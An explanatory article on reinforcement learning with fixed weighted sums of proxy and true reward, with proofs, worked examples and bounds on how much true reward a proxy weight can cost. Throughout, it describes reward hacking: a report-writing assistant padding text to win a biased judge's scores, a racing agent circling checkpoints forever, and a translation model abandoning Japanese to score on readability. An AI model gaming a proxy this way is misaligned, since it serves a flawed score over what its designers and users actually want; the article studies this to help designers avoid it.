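# Fixed weighted sums of proxy and true reward: how much true reward they lose

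## What is a fixed blend of proxy and true reward, and why use one?

In reinforcement learning, a fixed blend is a weighted sum of two reward signals whose weights stay the same throughout training. The true reward measures what the designer wants but is hard to obtain or slow to arrive. The proxy reward is plentiful and easy to obtain but tracks the true reward imperfectly. Designers blend the two because the true reward alone often carries too little information to learn from, while the proxy alone can teach the wrong behavior. Developers who must balance several conflicting objectives typically resort to fixed weighted sums, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

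Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the current state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, called the reward. The state then changes, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance.

For an assistant that writes research reports, the state is the request plus everything the assistant has written so far, an action is the next step (a search, a new paragraph, a correction), and an episode is one finished report of twenty steps. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a grade that arrives at step twenty keeps about 83% of its value. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model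 training sets γ to 1, so that length alone does not shrink the reward for a correct answer, and this example does the same. Because chance affects every episode, we judge a policy by its expected return, written J, which is the average over many episodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A policy that is optimal for one reward may be poor for another.

The designer wants the assistant to write a report that a specialist would approve after careful checking. The true reward R is therefore an expert's grade for the finished report, between 0 and 1. The proxy P comes from an automatic judge, a second language model that scores each of the twenty steps between 0 and 1 within seconds; P for the whole report is the average of those scores. (Language-model developers would call the expert's grade an outcome reward and the judge's scores process rewards.) According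 to Yang and colleagues, the known faults of such judges include a bias toward wordy answers and limited reliability on factually complex tasks. A padded report with a confident tone could therefore score well at every step and still fail the expert's check. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same distinction more abstractly, between a reward function that represents the designer's preferences, which are too complex to specify exactly, and an approximation of it that the agent optimizes.

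### Two meanings of "sparse"

Researchers often describe the true reward as sparse, and they use the word for two different conditions.

A reward can be sparse within an episode. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) defines a sparse reward as one that is zero for most states and actions, such as +1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The expert's grade is sparse because it arrives only when the report is complete, and a beginner almost never earns it. If the assistant gets each of twenty steps right with probability 0.8, and one wrong step makes the report fail, then only about one in 87 of its reports succeeds (0.8²⁰). Yang and colleagues note more generally that the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain.

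Rare successes are a problem for popular training methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in 87, about 91% of groups contain no success. Every answer in such a group has the same true reward, so none scores above the average and the true reward contributes nothing to the update. Even when an answer succeeds, its true reward is a single number for twenty steps, which doesn't show which steps earned it.

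A reward can also be sparse across episodes, because each observation takes someone's time. If an expert needs half an hour to grade a report, grading 10,000 training reports takes 5,000 hours. Grading a random 1% of them takes 50 hours and yields 100 grades. If each grade is pass or fail, that is enough to estimate the assistant's pass rate only to within about ten percentage points either way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "sparse human feedback" in this sense.

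Paul Christiano gave the rarely observed case a name, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in an informal essay. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), of which he was a co-author, draws heavily on that essay and supplies the definition: the agent receives its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes, yet its performance still counts on all of them. The obvious baseline is to throw away the ungraded episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which generally learns very slowly. The challenge is to use the ungraded episodes too, and ideally to learn almost as fast as if someone had graded everything. (The term has a second formal version. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that the reward is available throughout a few training environments and entirely missing in a wider set.)

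*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the idea behind the blend, which is to combine occasional calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy. In its example, a cleaning robot's true reward is a detailed human evaluation. Asking the person whether the room is clean takes less effort, and checking for visible dirt takes even less. Either substitute can fail. For example, checking for visible dirt misses a mess under the rug. The proxy can also be learned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the reward function, using human comparisons on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

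When the true reward comes only at the end, the proxy has to provide useful information about intermediate steps. If the true reward is instead rarely observed, a proxy score for the whole report would already help, provided that it is available for every report. The assistant's expert grade comes only at the end and is rarely observed, so the judge helps in both ways by scoring intermediate steps and every report.

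### The two ways to write the blend

With a proxy weight w between 0 and 1, the blended reward is

(1−w)R + wP.

The blend is the two-reward case of a standard construction in multi-objective reinforcement learning, a weighted sum of rewards whose weights add up to 1. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this construction. Because expectation is linear, a policy's expected return under the blend is (1−w)J_R + wJ_P, where J_R is its expected true return and J_P is its expected proxy return.

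Practitioners often leave the true reward alone and add a multiple of the proxy:

R + λP, with λ = w/(1−w).

Dividing the first form by 1−w gives the second, with λ = w/(1−w). Because 1−w is positive, this doesn't change which policy scores highest. A weight of w = 0.25 gives λ = 1/3. A weight of w = 2/3 gives λ = 2, so a point from the judge counts twice as much as a point from the expert. The inverse is w = λ/(1+λ). The plain sum R + P, which Gupta and colleagues call the naive way to combine a designer's hints with the original reward, has λ = 1 and w = 1/2.

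R + λP is 1+λ times as large as the form whose weights sum to 1, so at λ = 2 it is three times as large. This factor doesn't change an exact optimizer's solution, but it makes a learner with a fixed step size take bigger steps, and it reduces the relative weight of any separate penalty in the training objective. Two experiments with the same relative weights can therefore behave differently if they use different forms.

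Adding P generally changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is an exception because the added reward has a special form that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### A weight means nothing without its scales

A proxy weight of 0.25 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of both rewards. If the proxy becomes c times as large, a multiplier λ on the new version acts like cλ on the old one. Suppose the training code adds the judge's twenty step scores instead of averaging them. Then w = 0.25, or λ = 1/3, acts like λ = 20/3, or w = 0.87, on the averaged scale. The judge's score gets most of the weight, even though w = 0.25 suggests that the expert's does.

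Missing grades can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. If the expert grades a random 1% of reports and the code counts every missing grade as zero, the expected contribution of the true reward falls to a hundredth of its intended size, and λ = 1/3 acts like λ = 33. Dividing each observed grade by the grading rate restores the intended weight on average, but it occasionally produces a very large reward, which makes updates noisier.

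Rewards with equal ranges can still influence learning unequally, because a reward's influence depends on how much it varies from one attempt to the next. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) simulated GRPO on an equally weighted sum of two rewards with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The high-variance reward dominated the training signal, and the other had negligible influence. By their formula, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the signal has a correlation of about 0.98 with the high-variance reward and 0.20 with the other. They also trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the plain sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and a text it produced in English scored 0.99 for readability.

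Blends of pass-or-fail verdicts and model scores are prone to scale mismatch. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines 0-or-1 rubric scores with a reward model's continuous outputs, and warns that in a direct sum the component with the larger numerical range outweighs smaller but critical ones. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) rejects weights on rewards because objectives can have different units. It has designers limit each objective's influence on the policy instead.

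A common remedy is to normalize each reward before summing, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. This makes the weights comparable but changes what they mean. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a weighted sum of raw rewards follows the objective with the stated weights, whereas with separately normalized rewards, each weight in the objective is divided by that reward's σ. If expert grades have a standard deviation of 0.4 and judge scores one of 0.1, a nominal w of 0.25 on normalized rewards is equivalent to λ = 4/3 on the raw ones, or w = 0.57.

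Even with a fixed weight on normalized rewards, the effective weight changes during training, because the rewards' standard deviations change as the policy changes. Some methods compute σ separately for each prompt, so the effective weight also differs between prompts. *Quark Medical Alignment* avoids the drift by measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on the starting model, and freezing them.

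### The best policy for the blend and the policy a learner reaches

Suppose both rewards range from 0 to 1, and the assistant could end up with any of three policies. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Expert grade (J_R) | Judge score (J_P) | Blend at w = 0.25 | Blend at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful research | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.733 |
| Padded research | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.688 | 0.833 |
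| Starting policy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.367 |

The policy that maximizes the blend depends on w. At w = 0.25 it is careful research, so including the proxy loses no true reward. At w = 2/3 it is padded research, whose expert grade is 0.20 below the best available. An exact optimizer of the blend can at most match the expected true return it would get at w = 0, because the policy that is optimal for R alone has the highest expected true return by definition.

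A separate question is which policy a particular learner will reach with the data and training time it has. Suppose that with w = 0 and a hundred expert grades the assistant hardly improves on its starting policy, while with w = 2/3 it gets as far as padded research. Then the weight that lowers the expert's grade by 0.20 at the optimum raises it by 0.30 for this learner. A theorist who proves that the proxy can only hurt and an engineer who reports that it helped may both be right about this assistant, and much of the disagreement about proxy weights comes from treating their claims as competing answers to the same question.

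*GDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the assigned weights. This finding is about training, since how hard a reward is to learn does not affect which policy is best for the sum. It suggests that setting the weight may not be enough to control a blend, because a judge's approval (the proxy) will usually be easier to win than an expert's (the true reward).

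Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, formally distinguished the objective reward, by which the designer measures success, from the internal reward, on which the agent acts, and asked when the two should differ. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in a small grid of corridors. The objective reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The internal reward was a weighted sum of the objective reward and a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The researchers searched for the best weights at each planning depth, the number of steps the bird could look ahead. A bird that could look eight steps ahead was effectively unlimited in this grid, and no internal reward beat the objective one. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, in some cases by as much as two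 more steps of planning would have.

A second experiment put no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan but hid the worm until the bird was on top of it. With the objective reward alone, the bird ate almost nothing, less than a bird moving at random. The best blend put weights of 0.147 on worms and 0.989 on the bonus, so λ was 6.7, and the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that could keep track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153 worms per step.

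So the best weight depended on the learner's limits, and it could be large. The assistant's designer should expect a less favorable result, for two reasons. The bonus was there to encourage exploration, not to estimate the number of worms, so it served a different purpose from a biased judge's scores. The researchers also chose its weight by simulating many birds and counting every worm, which a designer with a hundred expert grades cannot do.

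## How does the optimal policy change as the proxy weight rises?

An exact optimizer changes policy in jumps as the proxy weight rises. It keeps the same policy over a range of weights, then switches at a single weight to a policy with a higher proxy return and a lower true return. For the research assistant, careful research stays optimal until λ = 0.8 (w = 0.44), where padded research becomes optimal.

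A small racing game with invented returns shows the full pattern. The agent earns true reward for reaching the finish, discounted so that a later finish is worth less, and proxy reward for passing checkpoints. At the start, it takes either the direct road or the checkpoint road. If it reaches the last checkpoint, it either heads for the finish or turns back to pass the same checkpoints again.

| Policy | At the start | At the last checkpoint | True return | Proxy return |
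|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finish directly | direct road | (never arrives) | 10 | 0 |
| B: collect checkpoints, then finish | checkpoint road | turn toward the finish | 8 | 6 |
| C: circle forever | checkpoint road | turn back | 0 | 10 |

### The value set is a convex polygon

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A problem with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, a finite but often huge number. Each one is a point on a chart with true return on the horizontal axis and proxy return on the vertical axis.

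Randomized policies fill the space between the points. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode, and plays A on heads and B on tails, has expected returns of (9, 3), halfway between A and B. Other odds give every other point on the line from A to B, and a lottery over all three policies can give any point in the triangle ABC. The value set is the set of all pairs of returns that policies can achieve. In this game it is that triangle, and in any finite problem with two rewards it is a convex polygon: a figure with straight sides and no dents. (In degenerate cases it shrinks to a line segment or a point.)

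An agent cannot get outside the polygon by randomizing afresh at every step instead of once per episode. A policy's return is a sum over state-action pairs, where each term is the pair's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The achievable lists of these counts form a polytope (a polygon's counterpart in more dimensions) whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Multiplying the counts by the rewards and adding up is linear, so it maps the polytope to a polygon whose corners also belong to deterministic policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2025) gives this proof for discounted problems with any number of rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for episodes of fixed length.

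### Each weight selects a corner

The blended return (1−w)J_R + wJ_P measures how far a point lies in the direction (1−w, w). At w = 0 this direction runs along the true-return axis, and as w rises it turns toward the proxy axis. We can find the blend-optimal policy, the one with the highest blended return for a given w, by sliding a line perpendicular to this direction outward across the polygon. The last point the line touches is the blend-optimal policy.

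The optimum is usually a corner of the polygon, and a slightly different weight usually gives the same corner. The optimum changes only at a weight where the corners at both ends of a side tie for the highest weighted sum. Such a weight is called a breakpoint. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses another common name, corner weight.

In the racing game, A and B tie when 10 = 8 + 6λ, which gives λ = 1/3. B and C tie when 8 + 6λ = 10λ, which gives λ = 2. A policy's true-reward loss is the best achievable true return minus the policy's own true return.

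| Multiplier λ | Weight w | Blend-optimal policy | True return | Proxy return | True-reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 0.25 | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2 | 0.25 to 0.67 | B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| above 2 | above 0.67 | C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 1.9 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 makes the agent lose all of its true return. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes a simpler case. An agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position, so it should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative. Almost every small change in c does not change the optimal policy, but a small change across zero reverses it.

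At a breakpoint, every mixture of the two tied policies is also optimal. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, both actions and all their mixtures have a blended return of 0.5, so an optimizer may produce a policy whose first reward is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

The optimal blended return, by contrast, changes continuously with w. Each policy's blended return is a straight line when plotted against w, and the optimal value is the highest of these lines at each weight. In the game it is the largest of 10 − 10w (for A), 8 − 2w (for B) and 10w (for C). The maximum of straight lines is convex and piecewise linear, so its slope is constant between breakpoints and increases at each one. Here the optimal value falls from 10 at w = 0 to 7.5 at the first breakpoint and 6.67 at the second, then rises to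 10 at w = 1.

Between w = 0.66 and w = 0.67, the optimal blended return rises only from 6.68 to 6.70, while the true return falls from 8 to 0, so a designer who watches only the blended return can miss the switch in policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows the same contrast for rewards in general. If the reward for every state and action changes by at most ε, the optimal value of each action changes by at most ε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other.

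Breakpoints can also help people choose a weight, because each one is an exchange rate between the two rewards. In *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy blend a reward for reducing a patient's symptoms with one for improving daily functioning. They report the range of weights for which each treatment is optimal instead of fixing the weight in advance. In their example, a doctor would recommend one treatment to patients willing to give up as much as seven points of symptom reduction for one point of functioning. A designer could read λ = 2 in the racing game the same way. Circling forever is optimal only for someone who would give up more than two points of true return for one point of proxy return, which nobody who regards the proxy as a mere stand-in would do.

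### Why more proxy weight never raises the true return

In the game, each switch raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This holds in every problem, and the proof needs only the definition of an optimal policy. Take two multipliers λ₁ < λ₂, neither of them negative. Let π₁ be an optimal policy at λ₁ and π₂ an optimal policy at λ₂. Write

g = J_P(π₂) − J_P(π₁) for the proxy return gained by moving from π₁ to π₂, and

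c = J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) for the true return given up.

Because π₁ is optimal at λ₁, its blended return there is at least that of π₂:

J_R(π₁) + λ₁J_P(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) + λ₁J_P(π₂), which rearranges to c ≥ λ₁g.

Because π₂ is optimal at λ₂, the comparison there goes the other way:

J_R(π₂) + λ₂J_P(π₂) ≥ J_R(π₁) + λ₂J_P(π₁), which rearranges to c ≤ λ₂g.

Together these give

λ₁g ≤ c ≤ λ₂g.

The outer terms imply (λ₂ − λ₁)g ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, g cannot be negative, so the proxy return never falls as the weight rises. Then c ≥ λ₁g ≥ 0, so the true return never rises. The true return lost is between λ₁ and λ₂ times the proxy return gained. For example, between λ = 1 and λ = 3, the racing agent moves from B to C. It gains 4 points of proxy return and loses 8 points of true return, which is between 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 4 = 12.

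Setting λ₁ = 0 confirms that, under exact optimization, no positive proxy weight can yield more true reward than a weight of zero. At best, a positive weight loses no true reward, as in the game for any λ below 1/3. The right-hand inequality also limits how much true reward a positive weight can lose, and bounds on that loss build on this inequality.

The inequality also implies that when the agent switches policies at a breakpoint, the ratio c/g equals the breakpoint, because λ₁ and λ₂ can be arbitrarily close to it on either side. Switching from A to B loses 2 points of true return and gains 6 of proxy return, a rate of 1/3. Switching from B to C loses 8 and gains 4, a rate of 2. As the weight rises, each later switch therefore loses more true return per point of proxy return gained.

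The proof works for any fixed set of policies, such as all those a particular neural network can represent, provided the optimizer finds the best policy in that set at both weights. It does not use the polygon or assume a finite number of states. Therefore, if a designer trains the same network at several weights and the true return rises with the proxy weight by more than measurement noise can explain, at least one of the runs did not reach its optimum.

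### How to find every breakpoint

A designer who can solve the problem exactly at any given weight can find all the breakpoints recursively, without trying a fine grid of weights.

1. Solve the problem at w = 0 and at w = 1.
2. Compute the multiplier at which the two solutions tie, which is the difference in their true returns divided by the difference in their proxy returns.
3. Solve the problem at that multiplier. If no policy beats the tied pair, the multiplier is a breakpoint, and there are no others between the two solutions.
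4. If a better policy appears, split the range there. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new policy and each of its two neighbors.

In the racing game, solving at the two ends of the range gives A (10, 0) and C (0, 10), which tie at λ = 10/10 = 1 with a value of 10 under R + λP. Solving at λ = 1 gives B, whose value is 8 + 6 = 14, so the search continues between A and B and between B and C. A and B tie at λ = 2/6 = 1/3 with a value of 10, and B and C tie at λ = 8/4 = 2 with a value of 20. No policy does better at either point, so the search ends after five solutions, three to find the policies and two to confirm the breakpoints.

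A single test in step 3 can rule out a whole range of weights because the optimal value is convex in w. Suppose A is optimal at w = 0 and still ties for optimal at w = 0.25. Between two points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so the optimal value between these weights can be no higher than A's value, which is linear in w. It can be no lower either, since A is always available, so A is optimal throughout the range. If k corners are optimal over some range of weights, the search needs 2k − 1 solutions, barring ties at the two ends. A grid of eleven weights, spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1, would narrow the first breakpoint only to between 0.2 and 0.3, and it could miss a policy that is optimal over a narrow range.

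The search always ends. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves this for a related algorithm by noting that |A|^|S| deterministic policies can produce only finitely many corner weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this type of procedure as essentially a multi-objective method, even though it uses ordinary single-reward solvers as subroutines.

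The best-known version, optimistic linear support, also works with more than two rewards. It solves at the extreme weights first, then keeps a queue of untested corner weights and tests the one with the largest possible improvement next. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* uses it with neural-network policies. The solver is then no longer exact, which makes step 3 less reliable. In the racing game, if training at λ = 1 had failed to find B, the search would have reported only one breakpoint, a direct switch from A to C at λ = 1.

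When each solution takes a lot of computation, a designer may prefer to stop early. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) repeatedly splits the range where the greatest possible regret remains, at the point where the lines of two known solutions cross. In the racing game, the lines of A and C cross at w = 1/2 at a height of 5. The optimal value is 10 at both ends, so by convexity it is at most 10 in between. An undiscovered policy could therefore improve on A and C by at most 5 (B improves on them by 2). Once B is known, the largest possible improvement anywhere is 1.33, and the designer might decide to stop there. But this guarantee covers only the blended return. Near λ = 2, B and C have almost equal blended returns, yet their true returns differ by 8.

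### Neighboring corners differ in one action

Li and colleagues found a second way to trace the corners. It uses a theorem that two deterministic policies joined by a side of the polygon almost surely choose different actions in exactly one state. So when the proxy weight passes a breakpoint, the optimal policy changes its action in only one state.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a positive probability of starting in every state. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible combinations of transition probabilities and rewards, so drawing those numbers at random from a continuous distribution would produce an exception with probability zero.

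Counting ties makes the result plausible. At a breakpoint both policies are optimal, and since an episode may start in any state, both must be optimal from every state. Wherever their actions differ, the two actions must tie. A tie in one state gives one equation in one unknown, λ, which generally has a solution, but the same λ would satisfy the equations for two states only by coincidence.

The formal proof uses the fact that every point on a side of the polygon comes from mixing the action probabilities of the two policies at its ends. If the policies differ in one state, shifting probability from one action to the other moves the returns along a straight line. If they differ in more than one state, the returns almost always follow a curve, which cannot be a side of a polygon.

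With this theorem, the designer needs to solve the full problem only once. Starting from that solution, the algorithm evaluates the |S| × (|A| − 1) policies that differ from it in the action taken in one state, moves to the neighbors on the front and repeats. Li and colleagues compared it with optimistic linear support on random problems with four rewards, five or eight states and five to eight actions. Both methods found all the corners efficiently in the smallest problems, but the running time of optimistic linear support grew much faster with problem size. These problems are tiny, and the algorithm needs to know all the transition probabilities, so the theorem is useful here mainly for what it implies about the structure of the optimum.

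The racing game fits the theorem, with a complication that explains the assumption about starting states. B and C differ only at the last checkpoint. A and B differ at the start, but A never reaches the last checkpoint, so its choice there does not affect its returns. A therefore has two versions. The first would turn toward the finish at the last checkpoint, and changing its choice at the start converts it into B. The second would turn back at the last checkpoint, and the same change converts it into C. No other single change to the second version alters its returns, so a search that began there would wrongly treat C as A's neighbor on the front, although it could still reach B from C. If some episodes began at the last checkpoint, the second version would have a lower true return than the first, and the optimizer would not choose it at w = 0.

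Language models fall outside the theorem's guarantee. Xu describes text generation as a problem in which the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or part of a word). Its transitions are therefore deterministic, which puts them among the measure-zero cases that "almost surely" excludes. Episodes also begin with a prompt, never in the middle of an arbitrary text. Exact coincidences are more likely in such problems, particularly when rewards take only a few values. If two equally common prompts have exactly the same trade-off between true and proxy reward, the optimal policy changes its answers to both at the same weight.

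Changing one action may sound minor, but it can change the returns greatly. Suppose a policy changes its action in state s and nowhere else. For either reward, the change in return is

d(s) × [Q(s, new action) − Q(s, old action)].

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy, and Q is the expected return from taking the given action in s and then following the old policy.

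The visit count can be large, because a policy applies its choice every time the agent comes back to the state. With γ = 0.99 it can reach 100, so a difference of 0.05 per visit can change the return by 5. The difference in Q can also be large when a single choice leads to a different part of the problem. The racing agent makes its starting choice once per episode, but everything that follows depends on it. Only this second effect applies to a language model, since the text grows with every token and no state occurs twice in an episode. The same visit count multiplies both rewards, so it affects the size of a switch but not the rate at which true return is exchanged for proxy return.

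### Ties at zero weight

At w = 0 the proxy has no influence, and several policies may share the highest true return. Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions and two rewards. Two of the actions tie for the highest first reward, 0.8, but one earns 0.2 on the second reward and the other earns 0.7. An optimizer that considers only the first reward may choose either. With any positive weight on the second reward, however small, it must choose the action that earns 0.7.

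The general statement uses the idea of a Pareto-optimal policy, which is one that no other policy matches on both returns and beats on at least one. Qiu and colleagues show that if both weights are positive, every blend-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal. With a weight of zero this can fail, because the optimizer may return a policy that another one matches on true return and beats on proxy return. (The mirror image occurs at w = 1, where a tiny weight on the true reward selects the best of the proxy-optimal policies.)

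In a finite problem, a small enough positive weight selects the true-optimal policy with the highest proxy return, so no true return is lost. The limit on the weight is the smallest ratio of true return lost to proxy return gained when switching from this policy to one with a higher proxy return. For example, if the racing game had a second direct road that was equally fast but passed a few checkpoints, its returns might be (10, 2). This road would tie with A at λ = 0 and be optimal for positive λ up to 1/2. Above that, B would be optimal, with 2 points less true return and 4 points more proxy return. If another policy had returns of (9.99, 5), the limit would drop to 0.0033, although crossing it would reduce true return by only 0.01.

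Such ties are common when the true reward depends only on the final result, because every route to a correct answer earns the same reward. Xu argues that small added rewards then break the ties and have large effects on behavior. If a policy chooses evenly among ten equally good actions, an arbitrarily small change in reward can move 90% of the probability, so that one action gets all of it. A designer can use this deliberately, for instance by adding a slight length penalty so that the model learns to give the shorter of two correct answers. But a biased proxy has just as strong an effect. Among reports that the expert would grade equally, a tiny weight on the automatic judge selects the one the judge scores highest, which may well be the wordiest.

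## How much true reward can a given weight cost?

At multiplier λ, the blend-optimal policy loses at most λ times the proxy return that it gains over the true-optimal policy. If λ is 0.1 and the gain is 3 points, the loss is at most 0.3 points. This is the right-hand inequality from the comparison of two multipliers, c ≤ λ₂g, with the smaller multiplier set to zero. The true return given up, c, is then the true-reward loss, L, so

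L ≤ λg,

where g is the gain in proxy return. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, prove the same bound for an agent that pays a penalty when outcomes differ from those its designer prefers. Their penalty is a proxy with the sign reversed.

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. If a policy's return under R + λP is within ε of the best possible, the true-optimal policy can beat it on the blend by at most ε, and the bound becomes L ≤ λg + ε. (For a shortfall of ε under (1−w)R + wP, the extra term is ε/(1−w), because R + λP is that blend multiplied by 1/(1−w).) Wu and colleagues point out that the argument does not give a value of ε for an actual training run.

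In the racing game, the agent can finish directly (A), collect checkpoints and then finish (B), or circle forever (C). The bound is exact at the first breakpoint and loose after it.

| Multiplier λ | Blend-optimal policy | Proxy return gained over A | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | B (tied with A) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | C (tied with B) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
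| 3 | C | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The exact loss is the sum, over the breakpoints already passed, of each breakpoint times the proxy return gained there. For C this gives 1/3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 10. The bound instead multiplies the total gain in proxy return by the current λ, so it keeps growing with λ even after the policy has stopped changing.

Before training, the designer doesn't know g, but the proxy's maximum score limits it. In the research-assistant example, careful research earns a judge score of 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, so no policy can gain more than 0.30. The loss is therefore at most 0.10 at λ = 1/3 and at most 0.60 at λ = 2. The actual losses are 0 and 0.20. If the proxy already scores the true-optimal policy highly, other policies can gain little proxy reward over it.

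A cruder bound needs only the range of the proxy at a single step. If the proxy always lies between P_min and P_max, two policies can differ by at most P_max − P_min at each step. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so

L ≤ λ(P_max − P_min)/(1−γ).

Wu and colleagues warn that a bound of this form can be loose when γ is close to 1. In their experiment, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it receives a penalty that rises with its distance from the goal, up to about 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.01 and, say, γ = 0.99, the bound would allow a loss of about 6.9 in a task where the total true reward is at most 1.

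### From the proxy's range to its error

The range bound treats the whole proxy as a possible source of harm, although a good proxy mostly repeats the true reward. To use that agreement, put the proxy on the scale of the true reward and write P = R + e, where e is the proxy error. The blend becomes

(1−w)R + w(R + e) = R + we.

The blend-optimal policy does at least as well on this sum as the true-optimal policy, so its loss is at most w times the extra error return that it collects. If e lies between e_min and e_max at every step, then

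L ≤ w(e_max − e_min)/(1−γ).

For undiscounted episodes of fixed length T, the factor 1/(1−γ) becomes T. The multiplier is now w, which never exceeds 1, whereas λ grows without limit as w approaches 1.

The assistant's three policies show how the error bound and the range bound differ. If each report is treated as a single step, the error is the judge's score minus the expert's grade. It is −0.10 for careful research, 0.35 for padded research and 0.10 for the starting policy, so the spread is 0.45. At w = 2/3, the error bound is 0.30 and the actual loss is 0.20. The range bound is 2 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 1.10, which is more than any policy could lose.

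The published version uses the largest absolute error instead of the spread. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove it in two steps in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and *STARC* (2023) contains the same lemmas.

1. If two reward functions differ by at most d at any step, then any policy's returns under them differ by at most d/(1−γ).
2. If a policy is optimal for the second reward, its loss under the first is at most twice that difference, because the second reward may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one.

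The rewards R and R + w·e differ by at most w·max|e|, so the loss is at most 2w·max|e|/(1−γ). This bound equals the spread bound when the errors extend equally far above and below zero. If a judge overrates by amounts ranging from 0 to 0.3, the spread is 0.3 and twice the largest error is 0.6, so the spread bound is half as large.

If every episode has the same length and the judge overrates every step by exactly 0.3, the spread is zero and the error does no harm. But the agent collects neither reward nor error after an episode ends. If it can influence the episode's length, the spread must therefore include zero as a possible error, and a constant error can matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues point out that a constant penalty that stops at the end of the episode can favor ending it sooner.

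*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the bound in the first of the two steps can be reached. The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's value in an approximate model can be from its real value. When only the rewards are wrong, by at most ε_R per step, the bound is ε_R/(1−γ). A state that always leads back to itself reaches this bound if its reward is off by ε_R, because the same error recurs at every step.

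An agent that chooses between two such loops can lose twice as much. Suppose the first loop has a true reward of 0.1 per step, which the proxy underrates by 0.1, and the second has a true reward of 0, which the proxy overrates by 0.1. At w = 0.5 both loops have a blended reward of 0.05, so an optimizer may choose the second. With γ = 0.99 it then loses 0.1/0.01 = 10. This equals the bound, 0.5 × 0.2/0.01, so no tighter bound is possible from w, γ and the spread alone.

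The bounds depend on the most extreme errors because optimization may select a policy that exploits them, however few they are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples with errors on only three transitions. The researchers took a policy from the worst quarter by true return and found the three transitions it used most. They then built a proxy by adding a bonus on those transitions to the true reward, set so that the proxy-optimal policy was in the worst quarter too. In three environments, the proxy-optimal policies were at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. These errors were built to mislead, so the results show what is possible, not what is typical. In a blend, a bonus of b shrinks to wb, and whether it is still optimal to collect the smaller bonus depends on how much true reward is lost by doing so.

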